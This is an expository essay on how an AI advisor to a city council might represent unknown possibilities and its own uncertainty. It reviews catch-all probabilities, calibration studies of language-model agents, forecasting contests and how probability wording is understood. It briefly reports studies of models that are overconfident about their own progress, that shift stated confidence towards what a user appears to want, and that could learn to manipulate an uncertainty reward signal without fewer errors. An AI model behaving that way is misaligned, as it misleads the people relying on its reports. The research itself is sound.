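The simplest way to report that a list of possibilities may be incomplete is to add a catch-all entry, "something not on this list", and reserve some probability for it. Many philosophers have thought that nobody could set that probability sensibly. The difficulty is clearest when new evidence arrives, because an unnamed hypothesis makes no specific predictions to compare with the evidence.

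Suppose the advisor gives "something else" a probability of 5%. The river gauge then rises during a dry, cold week, which the causes on the list would produce only 1% of the time. This seems to be evidence that something else is going on. To calculate how strong it is, the advisor needs to know how often "something else" would produce such a rise:

| Chance of the rise if the cause is not on the list | New probability of "something else" |
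|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 72% |

The advisor has no basis for choosing a row, because it doesn't know what the unlisted cause is. It could leave the catch-all without a number and make every other figure conditional, as in "25%, if this list of causes is complete", and still compare the listed causes. But the council has to decide about the wall even if the list is incomplete, so it would have to supply the missing figure itself.

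de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the philosophers gave up too easily. Someone who can't say what a hypothesis contains may still know a good deal about it. In de Canson's example, a person receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has a reason to expect that today's theories will fail too. De Canson adds that people often struggle just as much to set probabilities for possibilities they can name.

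This reply is convincing, and it shows that the number should come from evidence about how often similar lists turn out to be incomplete, such as the friend's taste or the history of physics. An advisor can collect this evidence in at least two ways.

#### Counting causes seen only once

During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had to allow for items that their records didn't yet contain. Good published the method, now called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953. Suppose the city has records of 50 pump failures, and 4 of them have causes that appear only once. The method estimates a 4/50, or 8%, chance that the next failure will have a cause that isn't in the records.

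To see why, we can take each failure out of the records in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 49. The cause is missing only for the four failures whose causes appear once in the records. So 8% of the failures would have been new to someone who knew about all the others, and the next failure should have about the same chance of being new.

The estimate assumes that failures keep arising in the same way. If the city replaces its pumps or the climate changes, the old records may be little help in predicting new causes. The estimate also rests on only four cases, and two more or fewer would change it to 12% or 4%. It also depends on how the city sorts its records. If the city files every failure under "electrical", "mechanical" or "blocked", there may be no causes seen only once, and the estimate would fall to zero even though the pumps were no safer.

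The 8% is also a share of failures, so the council needs to know how often the pumps fail. If they fail in 10% of heavy storms, the chance of a failure from a new cause is 0.8% per storm. The estimate doesn't include how much damage the new cause would do.

Even so, a count of this kind is a useful check on intuition. In preliminary experiments, Smithson found that people with no prior beliefs about what they might find built up a list sensibly, much as biologists do when they sample species. When people had prior beliefs or stereotypes, these overrode everything else. An AI advisor may have the same problem, because it will almost always have prior beliefs about why pumps fail.

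#### Keeping a record of surprises

Physicists report how far off a measurement may be, based mostly on the sources of error they know about. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones. The later values fell outside the stated ranges much more often than they should have. Careful physicists with good instruments had repeatedly missed flaws in their methods. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated margin.

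Someone who knows about past surprises can widen the next range by the amount they suggest, without knowing what will go wrong. The wider range makes some allowance for unlisted causes, because the correction comes from outside the model.

An advisor could keep a similar record of its lists. After each event, someone would note whether the cause had been on the list. If it was missing in 12 of 200 cases, the advisor could start with a catch-all of 6% and adjust it for the kind of question. This is the grouping of past judgements that Knight described. However, most entries would concern small failures, such as blocked drains, and may be a poor guide to disasters. A new version of the AI might also miss different causes, so its developer would need to test it again on old cases it hasn't seen.

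### Signs that the list is wrong

The advisor can also tell the council in advance what would make it doubt its list. For the flood wall, it might name three signs:

- The gauge rises for two days without rain or melting snow.
- The ground below the dam is wet in a dry week.
- The river's crest falls outside the advisor's 90% range in three of the next five springs.

None of these requires the advisor to know what it has missed. The council can work out how seriously to take the third. If the ranges were right and the springs were independent, three or more misses in five years would happen less than 1% of the time.

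The advisor has to choose the signs beforehand, because an AI that searches the data afterwards can always find something odd. For example, a city with 5,000 sensor readings a day will get about five "one in a thousand" readings daily, even if nothing is wrong.

A sign is useful only if someone has agreed what to do about it. For example, the agreement might be that an engineer inspects the dam within two days if the ground below it is wet. The council then doesn't have to estimate how probable "something else" has become, which avoids the problem with the gauge calculation above.

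### What a council can do about it

An advisor could end every report with the sentence "There may be unknown unknowns." That would always be true, so the council would learn nothing from it. It would also apply equally to building the wall and to not building it. To affect a choice, the advisor has to make the warning stronger in some cases than in others, and explain which options a surprise would harm more.

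A catch-all figure can meet both requirements. Suppose the listed causes give a 17% chance of a flood, and the advisor adds 5% for a flood from some other cause. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the two kinds of flood never happen together. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| What the advisor reports | Expected cost without the wall | Expected cost with the wall | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
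| Listed causes only, 17% | 34 | 40 | No wall |
| Another 5%, which the wall would stop | 44 | 40 | Wall |
| Another 5%, which the wall would not stop | 44 | 50 | No wall |

The same 5% reverses the decision in the second row but not in the third, where it adds 10 to the cost of both options. An unlisted flood might come over the bank or up through the drains behind the wall. The advisor can't know which, but it can report what share of past surprises a wall would have stopped. If that share is at least 60%, the council should build the wall, because the chance of a flood that the wall prevents would then be at least 20%.

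Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) give the most detailed advice on such decisions in *Grappling with Ignorance*. They reserve the word "ignorance" for situations in which people can't identify some of the important outcomes. People who don't recognise their ignorance implicitly give a surprise a probability of zero. Roy and Zeckhauser recommend a quick check of most decisions, followed by a closer look at those that involve high stakes, unfamiliar circumstances or strong emotions. If the danger seems real, they favour making flexible and diversified choices, or waiting for more information.

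In their hypothetical example, a decision is worth 1,000 if nothing surprising happens and 0 if there is a damaging surprise. The checks identify the 5% of decisions in which surprises are a serious threat. For those decisions, precautions reduce the value of a normal outcome to 960 but raise the value after a surprise to 400. The totals imply that precautions also cut the chance of a surprise from 40% to 20%. With the cost of checking included, the average value of a decision rises from 979 to 991.2.

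Almost all of that gain comes from one decision in twenty, so the method depends on identifying those decisions. If precautions always halved the chance of a surprise, they would be worth taking in this example only when that chance was above about 6%. An advisor that reported 2% for one decision and 15% for another would therefore be useful, even if both figures were rough.

Roy and Zeckhauser took their evidence about how people behave from literature, including *Hamlet* and the story of the Trojan horse, because telling participants in an experiment to expect a surprise would spoil it. Stories can show how people react when something unimagined happens, but not how often it happens, since authors prefer eventful plots. Roy and Zeckhauser also warn that memorable stories lead people to overestimate how often such events happen.

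Ordinary probability can include unlisted possibilities as one extra entry, "something else." De Canson defends this view in principle, and Roy and Zeckhauser adopt it in practice, since their example is a standard decision tree with a branch for surprises. Once the advisor has a probability for "something else" and a rough estimate of the damage, the council can include them in its calculation like any other risk. But it can't protect the city in the same way, because nobody can reinforce a weak point that nobody has found. A stronger wall, for example, doesn't keep out water that comes in through the drains. Fauriat notes that an engineer who makes a structure 1.5 times as strong as necessary is still assuming that the listed ways of failing are the important ones.

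The council therefore needs some protection that works against many causes. Suppose it could buy mobile pumps for 2 that would halve the damage from any flood the wall doesn't stop. If the chance of such a flood is 5%, the expected loss is 10, and the pumps save 5. At 1%, they save only 1. The pumps are worth buying when the chance is above 2%, so even a rough catch-all figure can be enough to decide whether to buy them. Money in reserve and a practised evacuation plan also help whatever the cause of the flood.

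Reversible steps have the same advantage. The city could put up temporary barriers this spring and learn where the water goes before pouring any concrete. Fauriat recommends exploring this way where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and keeping a safety margin elsewhere. The city can't test a dam by letting it fail, so there it has to rely on inspection and reserves.

Delay is also risky. Roy and Zeckhauser warn that people who recognise their ignorance often freeze and wait for something they can't define. A council that has just read about unlisted causes of flooding may do the same, even though the river will rise in April. An advisor that recommends waiting should name the sign it is waiting for and the date by which the council should decide even if the sign hasn't appeared.

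## What AI systems can tell about their own uncertainty

Most AI advisors today run on a language model, which writes by choosing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. When such an advisor reports how unsure it is, the estimate comes from one of four sources: the probabilities the model assigns to the words, the agreement among repeated answers, a number the model writes when asked, or measurements of activity inside its network.

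### Four ways to estimate doubt

Suppose the council asks what year the old dam was finished, since its age affects how likely it is to fail. As the model writes its answer, it gives every possible next word a probability. If "1931" gets 60% and "1948" gets 40%, those figures are a first estimate of its uncertainty. The model computes them anyway, though many companies don't let customers see them.

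Word probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about phrasing. A model that is sure of the year might still split its probability between the answers "1931" and "It was finished in 1931". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, add that longer answers accumulate more apparent doubt. If longer answers are also wrong more often, a measure based on word probabilities can seem to detect errors when it only detects length.

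Researchers avoid the phrasing problem by asking the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If six of ten answers give 1931, in whatever wording, and four give 1948, the model's support for 1931 is 60%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and agreement shows only that the model is consistent, since a model that had learned the wrong year might give it all ten times. Grouping is harder for an AI that takes actions, because two different database queries may return the same river records, and the same query may return different records after an update.

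The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any system and takes little extra computation. But the model generates "90%" by the same process as the rest of its answer, and Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers and to hedge less than people do. The numbers can also shift towards what the user seems to want, so a councillor who obviously favours the wall might get a more confident answer than a sceptic.

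Researchers with access to the network can also train a probe, a small program that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right. Usually only the developer has this access. Probes have detected signs of an error before it appeared in the text. They have also separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer, a distinction that word probabilities alone don't reveal. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for actions in a long task.

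This evidence suggests that a model's network can contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence leaves out. A stated confidence of 80% may be right on average but not reflect the information in the network about a particular answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* takes the practical view that all that matters is whether the ratings predict errors. That is reasonable for a probability, which the council can compare with results, but not for the reasons an advisor gives for its doubt.

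### Why a single model shows no disagreement

The entropy formula measures epistemic uncertainty by how much several models disagree, but a council normally consults only one. With a single model the disagreement is zero, so the formula gives all the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning due to chance. That would include all 0.97 bits of entropy in the 60/40 split over the dam, although the dam was finished in a particular year that the city archive may record. Asking the question ten times doesn't help, because all ten answers come from the same model.

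Developers can create some disagreement by training several small add-ons for the same model, then compare the results. This is only a rough substitute for separate models, since the add-ons share nearly everything the original learned, including its mistakes.

Another method checks whether the question is ambiguous. Perhaps workers finished the dam in 1931 and rebuilt it in 1948, so both answers are right, depending on what "finished" means. The advisor can write clarified versions of the question, such as "When was the original dam finished?", and answer each one several times. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the original question was ambiguous. If they still vary within a version, the advisor lacks the fact. The council can then tell the advisor which meaning it intended or look for the missing fact in the archive. Lin and colleagues describe a method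 of this kind that Hou and others published in 2024.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model's stated confidence is informative only if it tends to be higher when the model is right, which is a separate property from calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* gives the example of a person who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. The two figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the 99% is badly calibrated because every answer given that figure is wrong.

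The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, three models from 2025. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the". Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

A model that is better at a task can usually tell its right answers from its wrong ones more easily, so the common measures partly reflect skill at the task. The study corrected for this with a ratio from psychology that compares the model's confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer with the same skill. A ratio of 1 means the ratings used all the available information, and 0 means they were worthless.

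The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were useful but could have been better. The correction can also reverse a comparison. By the common measure, DeepSeek's ratings of positive and negative sentences were better than Mistral's ratings of speech and writing, but worse by the corrected ratio. A council choosing between advisors should therefore compare them on the same questions. It also shouldn't assume these ratios apply to flood forecasts, which are much harder than two-way choices about a sentence.

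In a second experiment, the prompt included a warning that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. All three models were generally less likely to give the risky answer after the warning, and GPT-5 was less likely to do so in every task. This is sensible for an AI that acts alone, but it could distort an advisor's report. If a council's request mentions that a missed flood would ruin the town, the model may predict a flood on weaker evidence. The council would then count the loss twice, once in the advisor's answer and again in its own break-even probability. The experiment measured choices between two answers, not stated probabilities, but a council can easily guard against the problem by asking for the probability in a request that doesn't mention the losses.

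### Confidence during long tasks

An advisor preparing a flood report may work through dozens of steps, such as searching archives, running models and checking results. Lin and colleagues tested how well models could predict, at each step, whether the whole task would succeed. Two models answered 300 questions that each required looking up several articles, with at most six steps per question. Two others carried out household tasks in a text simulation, with at most 50 steps per task. The table gives the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. Positive figures mean overconfidence.

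| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in the task. The longest runs are mostly the ones going badly, and the models didn't lower their estimates enough to account for that. Gemini, the strongest of the four, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5 but was worse calibrated, although its late-task figure comes from only 13 readings.

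An average over all the steps can hide overconfidence in the late steps, because underconfidence in the early ones cancels it out. When Lin and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5's estimates to match its overall record, the average error fell from 12.5 points to 2.8, but the late errors hardly changed. An advisor's calibration record should therefore include separate results for the end of long jobs, when somebody has to decide whether to accept the result.

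For the household tasks, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with a simple rule based only on the number of steps taken. The rule beat Qwen3.5's forecasts on calibration, overall accuracy and telling successes from failures. Compared with Gemini's forecasts, the rule was much better calibrated but worse at telling successes from failures. So a council waiting for a long analysis may learn as much from how long the work is taking as from the advisor's assurance that it is going well.

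A model's confidence in a single step can be just as misleading. In household tasks where Qwen3.5 made a mistake, its stated confidence in the first wrong step averaged 86%, and it completed only 10% of those tasks.

An AI can be perfectly calibrated about each step of an analysis and still misjudge the chance that the whole analysis is right. Suppose a flood report takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they all depend on the same data file, and go wrong only when the file is wrong, the chance is 90%. To estimate the overall chance, the AI has to know how its possible errors are connected, and ten separate confidence figures don't contain that information.

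*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* similarly found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five sets of shopping, household and website tasks. The average gap between stated confidence and success ranged from 24 to 66 points. Newer models may do better, but given Gemini's results, a council shouldn't assume so just because they succeed more often.

### Forecasting real events

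AI systems do much better at forecasting public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, programs built around AI models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The scores varied so much between questions that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

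Such a tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points worse than the professionals, so a council combining several AI forecasts should choose bots with good records.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that test date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the question, but the institute also accepts that its extrapolation from the old forecasts becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this weakness, because the people and the bots forecast in the same season.

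AI systems can forecast world events well but predict their own success badly, probably in part because forecasting provides better feedback. A public forecasting question has clear wording and an answer that is later known, so developers can test a bot on hundreds of past questions and correct its recurring errors. An AI in the middle of an unfamiliar task has few comparable past cases. The two kinds of test also measure different things. Forecasting tests evaluate a whole system that its developers have tuned, whereas Lin and colleagues mostly examined a model's uncorrected statements about itself.

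In an AI's flood report to a council, "The chance of a flood this spring is 25%" is a forecast like those on Metaculus. "I have found all the relevant river records" is the AI's judgement of its own work, which the council has more reason to check. Forecasting contests score only the probability, so they don't show whether an advisor is right about why it is unsure or how far new evidence would move its estimate.

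### When the request is unclear

Sometimes a model has all the facts it needs but doesn't know what the user wants. Kirchhof and colleagues treat this underspecification as a separate kind of uncertainty. Users often leave out information at the start of a conversation, and the task may not be settled yet. The model might reduce this uncertainty by asking the user a question, but not by gathering more data about the subject.

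Suppose the council asks whether a $40 million wall is worth building "to protect the centre". If the centre means only the shops, a flood would cost $120 million and the break-even probability is 33%. If it also includes the old town, a flood would cost $200 million and the break-even probability is 20%. At a 25% chance of a flood, the wall is worth building only on the second reading, so the advisor should ask which one the council means. If it treated the two readings as equally likely, it would put the loss at $160 million and report that the wall exactly breaks even, which is wrong on both readings. At a 35% chance of a flood, the wall is worth building on either reading, so the advisor could state its assumption and continue.

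A single confidence score doesn't show whether a task is difficult or its instructions are incomplete, because either can lower the score. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested whether models could report the two separately. At every step, the model first rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chose an action and rated its confidence in that action. If the first rating was 0.5 or more, the model had to ask for clarification instead of acting.

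The researcher made half the tasks vague on purpose. A shopping request lost details such as colour or material, and a household instruction became "put a mug somewhere". If the model asked about a vague task, it received the full instructions. Five models produced these results:

| Model | Shopping: vague requests it asked about | Shopping: questions about vague requests | Household: vague requests it asked about | Household: questions about vague requests |
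|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 24% | 73% | 71% |

The second and fourth columns show the percentage of each model's questions that were justified. A model that asked at random would score about 50%, and two of the models scored lower on the shopping tasks. Some of their questions marked as unjustified may have been reasonable, because a request counted as vague only if the researcher had removed something from it, and some of the original shopping requests may also have been incomplete.

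Separating the two kinds of doubt still helped. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the five models averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, both roughly 0.28 higher than when the same models gave only a single confidence rating. This is some of the best evidence that distinguishing kinds of uncertainty can improve what an AI does, although the low shopping score shows that the labels are far from reliable.

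The results depended heavily on the threshold for asking. When the researcher raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of vague household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's overall score improved. A rating of 0.6 evidently means different things from different models, so a city that replaces its advisor would have to set the threshold again.

The extra reporting also lowered the average success rate across all the models and tasks, from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the two separate ratings. In one set of website tasks, the rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some of the failures, the model wrote at length about whether the request was complete and did little reasoning about the action. An advisor that has to label half a dozen kinds of uncertainty while it analyses the river could do the analysis worse. The city might avoid this by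 having the advisor finish the analysis before writing the uncertainty report, but the study didn't test that.

### What training rewards

Training affects how often a model admits doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of marking models rewards guessing. Most tests give one mark for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.1 marks on average if it guesses and none if it admits that it doesn't know. Developers who use these marks to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess.

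Kalai and colleagues propose deducting marks for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 3 × (1 − p) marks from answering. This is positive only when p is above 75%, a threshold like the break-even probability for the wall. The penalty discourages wild guesses, but it teaches the model only when to answer. The model would answer whether it was 76% or 99% sure, and a council would want to know which.

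Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated language model must invent some answers about facts that appeared only once in its training text. The year a small town finished its dam could well be such a fact. The minimum rate of invented answers depends on how many such facts there are, much as the Good–Turing estimate uses causes seen only once to predict new ones. An advisor can still avoid giving a false date by looking the date up or declining to answer.

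In 2022, researchers found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that later training on people's preferences made their stated confidence less reliable. Some newer methods reward well-judged doubt directly. Lin and colleagues describe one that rewards a model for stopping a task that would have failed and penalizes it for stopping one that would have succeeded. This teaches the model to weigh the consequences of stopping as well as the risk of an error. Lin and colleagues warn that rewards tied to an uncertainty signal can also lead a model to manipulate the signal without making fewer mistakes.

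Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. An advisor that remembered last month's council debate might not need to ask what "the centre" means. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that an earlier version listed "express uncertainty" and "ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours.

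Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The version published in January 2026 similarly says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. An advisor that hedged every sentence to protect itself would break this rule, as would an overconfident one.

Such rules state developers' aims, and the experiments above show how far some models have fallen short of similar ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The dam question is a small example of such a case. A model could satisfy a general instruction to express uncertainty by answering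 "1931, though I may be wrong". A more useful answer for the council would be "I find two dates, 1931 and 1948, and the second may be a rebuilding. The city archive should be able to confirm both."

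## How wording and format change what people understand

A calibrated estimate is of little use if the council reads it as a different number. The advisor has to express its 25% in words, figures or a chart, and experiments show that this choice affects how people interpret the estimate and what they do about it.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, recalls an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

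Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. According to Fischhoff's article in Issues in Science and Technology, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%. Neither they nor their readers could tell from the wording that they disagreed about the risk. The town downstream, which should build a wall if the chance of a flood is above 40%, couldn't use such a phrase to decide.

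David Wark's CIA survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

To reduce misunderstanding, the IPCC publishes a probability range for each of its likelihood terms, but most readers never see the list. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the terms on 25 groups of people in 24 countries. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University reports that most people took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, to mean about 70%.

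That difference could reverse the city's decision. Suppose the advisor writes that the wall would "very likely" hold. If the chance of it holding is 90%, the break-even probability of a flood rises from 20% to 22%, and the city should still build if the chance of a flood is 25%. A councillor who reads the phrase as 70% gets a break-even probability of 29% and votes against the wall.

Considerably more people read the words as the IPCC intended when the numbers were printed beside them, and for the most extreme terms the share doubled. Budescu (2016) also proposed letting IPCC authors narrow the printed range when their data allow it. The council could decide whether to build from "unlikely (22–28%)" but not from "unlikely (0–33%)", although with the narrower range the word "unlikely" adds nothing to the numbers.

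### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey similar probabilities and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, UK residents took "unlikely" to mean about 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. They then completed a sentence about a flood by choosing a reason. When the sentence began "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 97% chose the reason against a flood, which was that the area was far from the river. When it used "there is a small possibility" instead, only 20% chose that reason.

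People also drew conclusions about the science. When a scientist in an imagined panel discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In another experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection:

| Wording | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 (average guess) | Readers who focused on it happening |
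|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

This is probably because people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone or to dismiss an extreme claim. But the effect was small or absent when the projected change was larger than readers expected, and the four versions in the table caused about the same concern. All the participants lived in the UK, and nobody has tested whether policymakers react the same way.

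"Unlikely" is the correct term for a 25% chance on both official scales, but the city should still build the flood wall. *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (University of Essex, 2025) quotes Juanchich making the same point about a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, a risk too serious for communities to ignore. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less willing to evacuate than players who read that it had "a small probability".

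They recommend the positive phrase for low probabilities that the evidence supports, and the negative one for claims that people can safely set aside. An advisor following this advice would have to decide which risks the council could set aside, and that depends on the council's costs. Giving the number avoids this problem, and in the experiment the numerical range did at least as well as the positive phrase. No wording is completely neutral, since "a 25% chance of a flood" also draws attention to the flood. The advisor can briefly mention the other outcome too by adding "and a 75% chance of no flood".

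### How officials respond to numbers

Intelligence agencies have often resisted attaching numbers to their judgments. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, US agencies wrote that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that worry is right, numbers should make leaders more willing to act and less interested in further information.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers. The officials read about proposed actions such as a raid to free hostages. Some saw the risks in words, such as "likely", and others saw percentages, such as 65%. One group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario and answered on seven-point scales:

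| | Risks in words | Risks in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The numbers made these officials more cautious, the opposite of what the agencies feared. Among the other 208 officials, who each read three scenarios, overall support for action fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49). Among 1,458 members of the public, support fell by 0.45 points (p < 0.001).

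Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the caution came from more careful thought or from a dislike of deciding by numbers. It may also have come from how they converted words into numbers. In the hostage scenario, analysts thought the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians. The study converted "unlikely" to 35%, but an earlier review of how people interpret such words put it at 16%. Officials who saw the number may therefore have read about a risk twice as high as the one their colleagues imagined.

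Numbers also let decision makers combine probabilities. It was "likely" that the hostages were in the building and, if so, "very likely" that soldiers could rescue them alive. As numbers, those chances were 65% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a 52% chance of a successful rescue, which is little better than a coin toss and lower than the words make it sound.

More caution is not always better. Officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's later survey tended to prefer gathering information even when analysts expected it to change little, and using numbers could strengthen that tendency.

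The 208 officials also estimated probabilities themselves. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme estimates than those who chose from seven phrases, and their error scores were 14% worse. The difference came mainly from the weakest estimators and was not statistically significant among the better half. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the problem, since an hour's instruction has markedly reduced overconfidence in other forecasters. The problem affects whoever writes the estimate, so if a well-calibrated AI writes it, the council gets the benefit of numbers without having to produce them.

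### Prediction sets

An advisor can also give a set of possible answers and state how often such sets contain the truth. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build them, because it works with almost any model, even one whose own probabilities are unreliable. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the usual version, which has four steps. Suppose the target is 90%:

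1. The developer sets aside cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on, such as 99 past springs. In 30 of these, the model gave a flood a probability of 25%, and 7 of them flooded. In the other 69, it gave a probability of 3%, and 2 flooded.
2. Each spring gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A dry spring scores 0.25 or 0.03, and a flood scores 0.75 or 0.97.
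3. The developer ranks the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Since 90 springs stayed dry, the threshold is 0.25.
4. For a new spring, the set includes every outcome that would score no more than the threshold.

This works because a new spring's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold. That holds only if the new spring resembles the old ones closely enough that they could have come in any order, which may not be true in a warming climate.

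Suppose the model gives this spring a 25% chance of a flood. "No flood" would score 0.25 and go into the set, while "flood" would score 0.75 and be left out. The council would receive a set containing only "no flood", with a valid 90% guarantee, even though a 25% chance of a flood is high enough that it should build the wall.

The guarantee holds on average over many springs, not for the particular spring the council faces. In the past records, the method's set was right in 67 of the 69 safer springs but in only 23 of the 30 riskier ones (77%). Hullman and colleagues point out that some published work wrongly describes these sets as "personalized" or "individualized". No method can guarantee the rate for each case without further assumptions about the data. Developers can aim for that rate within chosen groups, such as springs with heavy snow, but they need more data.

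A set also doesn't show how likely each of its members is. The council would learn almost nothing from a set containing both "flood" and "no flood", but it could compare a calibrated 25% with the break-even probability. Sets do suit people who want to protect themselves against the worst outcome in the set. They may also help when there are many possible answers. For example, a doctor looking at a photograph of a rash might not think of Lyme disease unless it appeared on a short list.

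### Showing uncertainty beside AI advice

In the first of two experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people each made 40 judgements between two outcomes, such as whether a student would pass or fail. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and how uncertain the AI was. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy a great deal. Seeing the uncertainty as well improved it a little more (p = 0.049), and people's confidence also matched their accuracy better.

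The second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single probability with a full spread of probabilities, and a simple dial with a more detailed plot of dots. Neither the extra information nor the type of chart made a significant difference.

These were favourable conditions. The researchers used the true answers to check that the uncertainty figures were good, which no advisor can do before a flood, and participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right. Even so, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty in the first experiment did better than the AI. They had little to add because they had the same information as the AI, whereas a council may know things that its advisor doesn't.

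Professionals with a real task had more trouble reading a forecast's uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* tested a forecast of staffing needs on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts. The width of a shaded band around the forecast line showed the uncertainty. When the researchers asked which days were most uncertain, many participants wrongly chose the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. A note explaining how to read the band didn't fix this.

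A council could easily misread a chart of river levels in the same way, assuming that the advisor knows least about the day when the band is highest. The staff had little difficulty with a display that marked the days when they needed to act.

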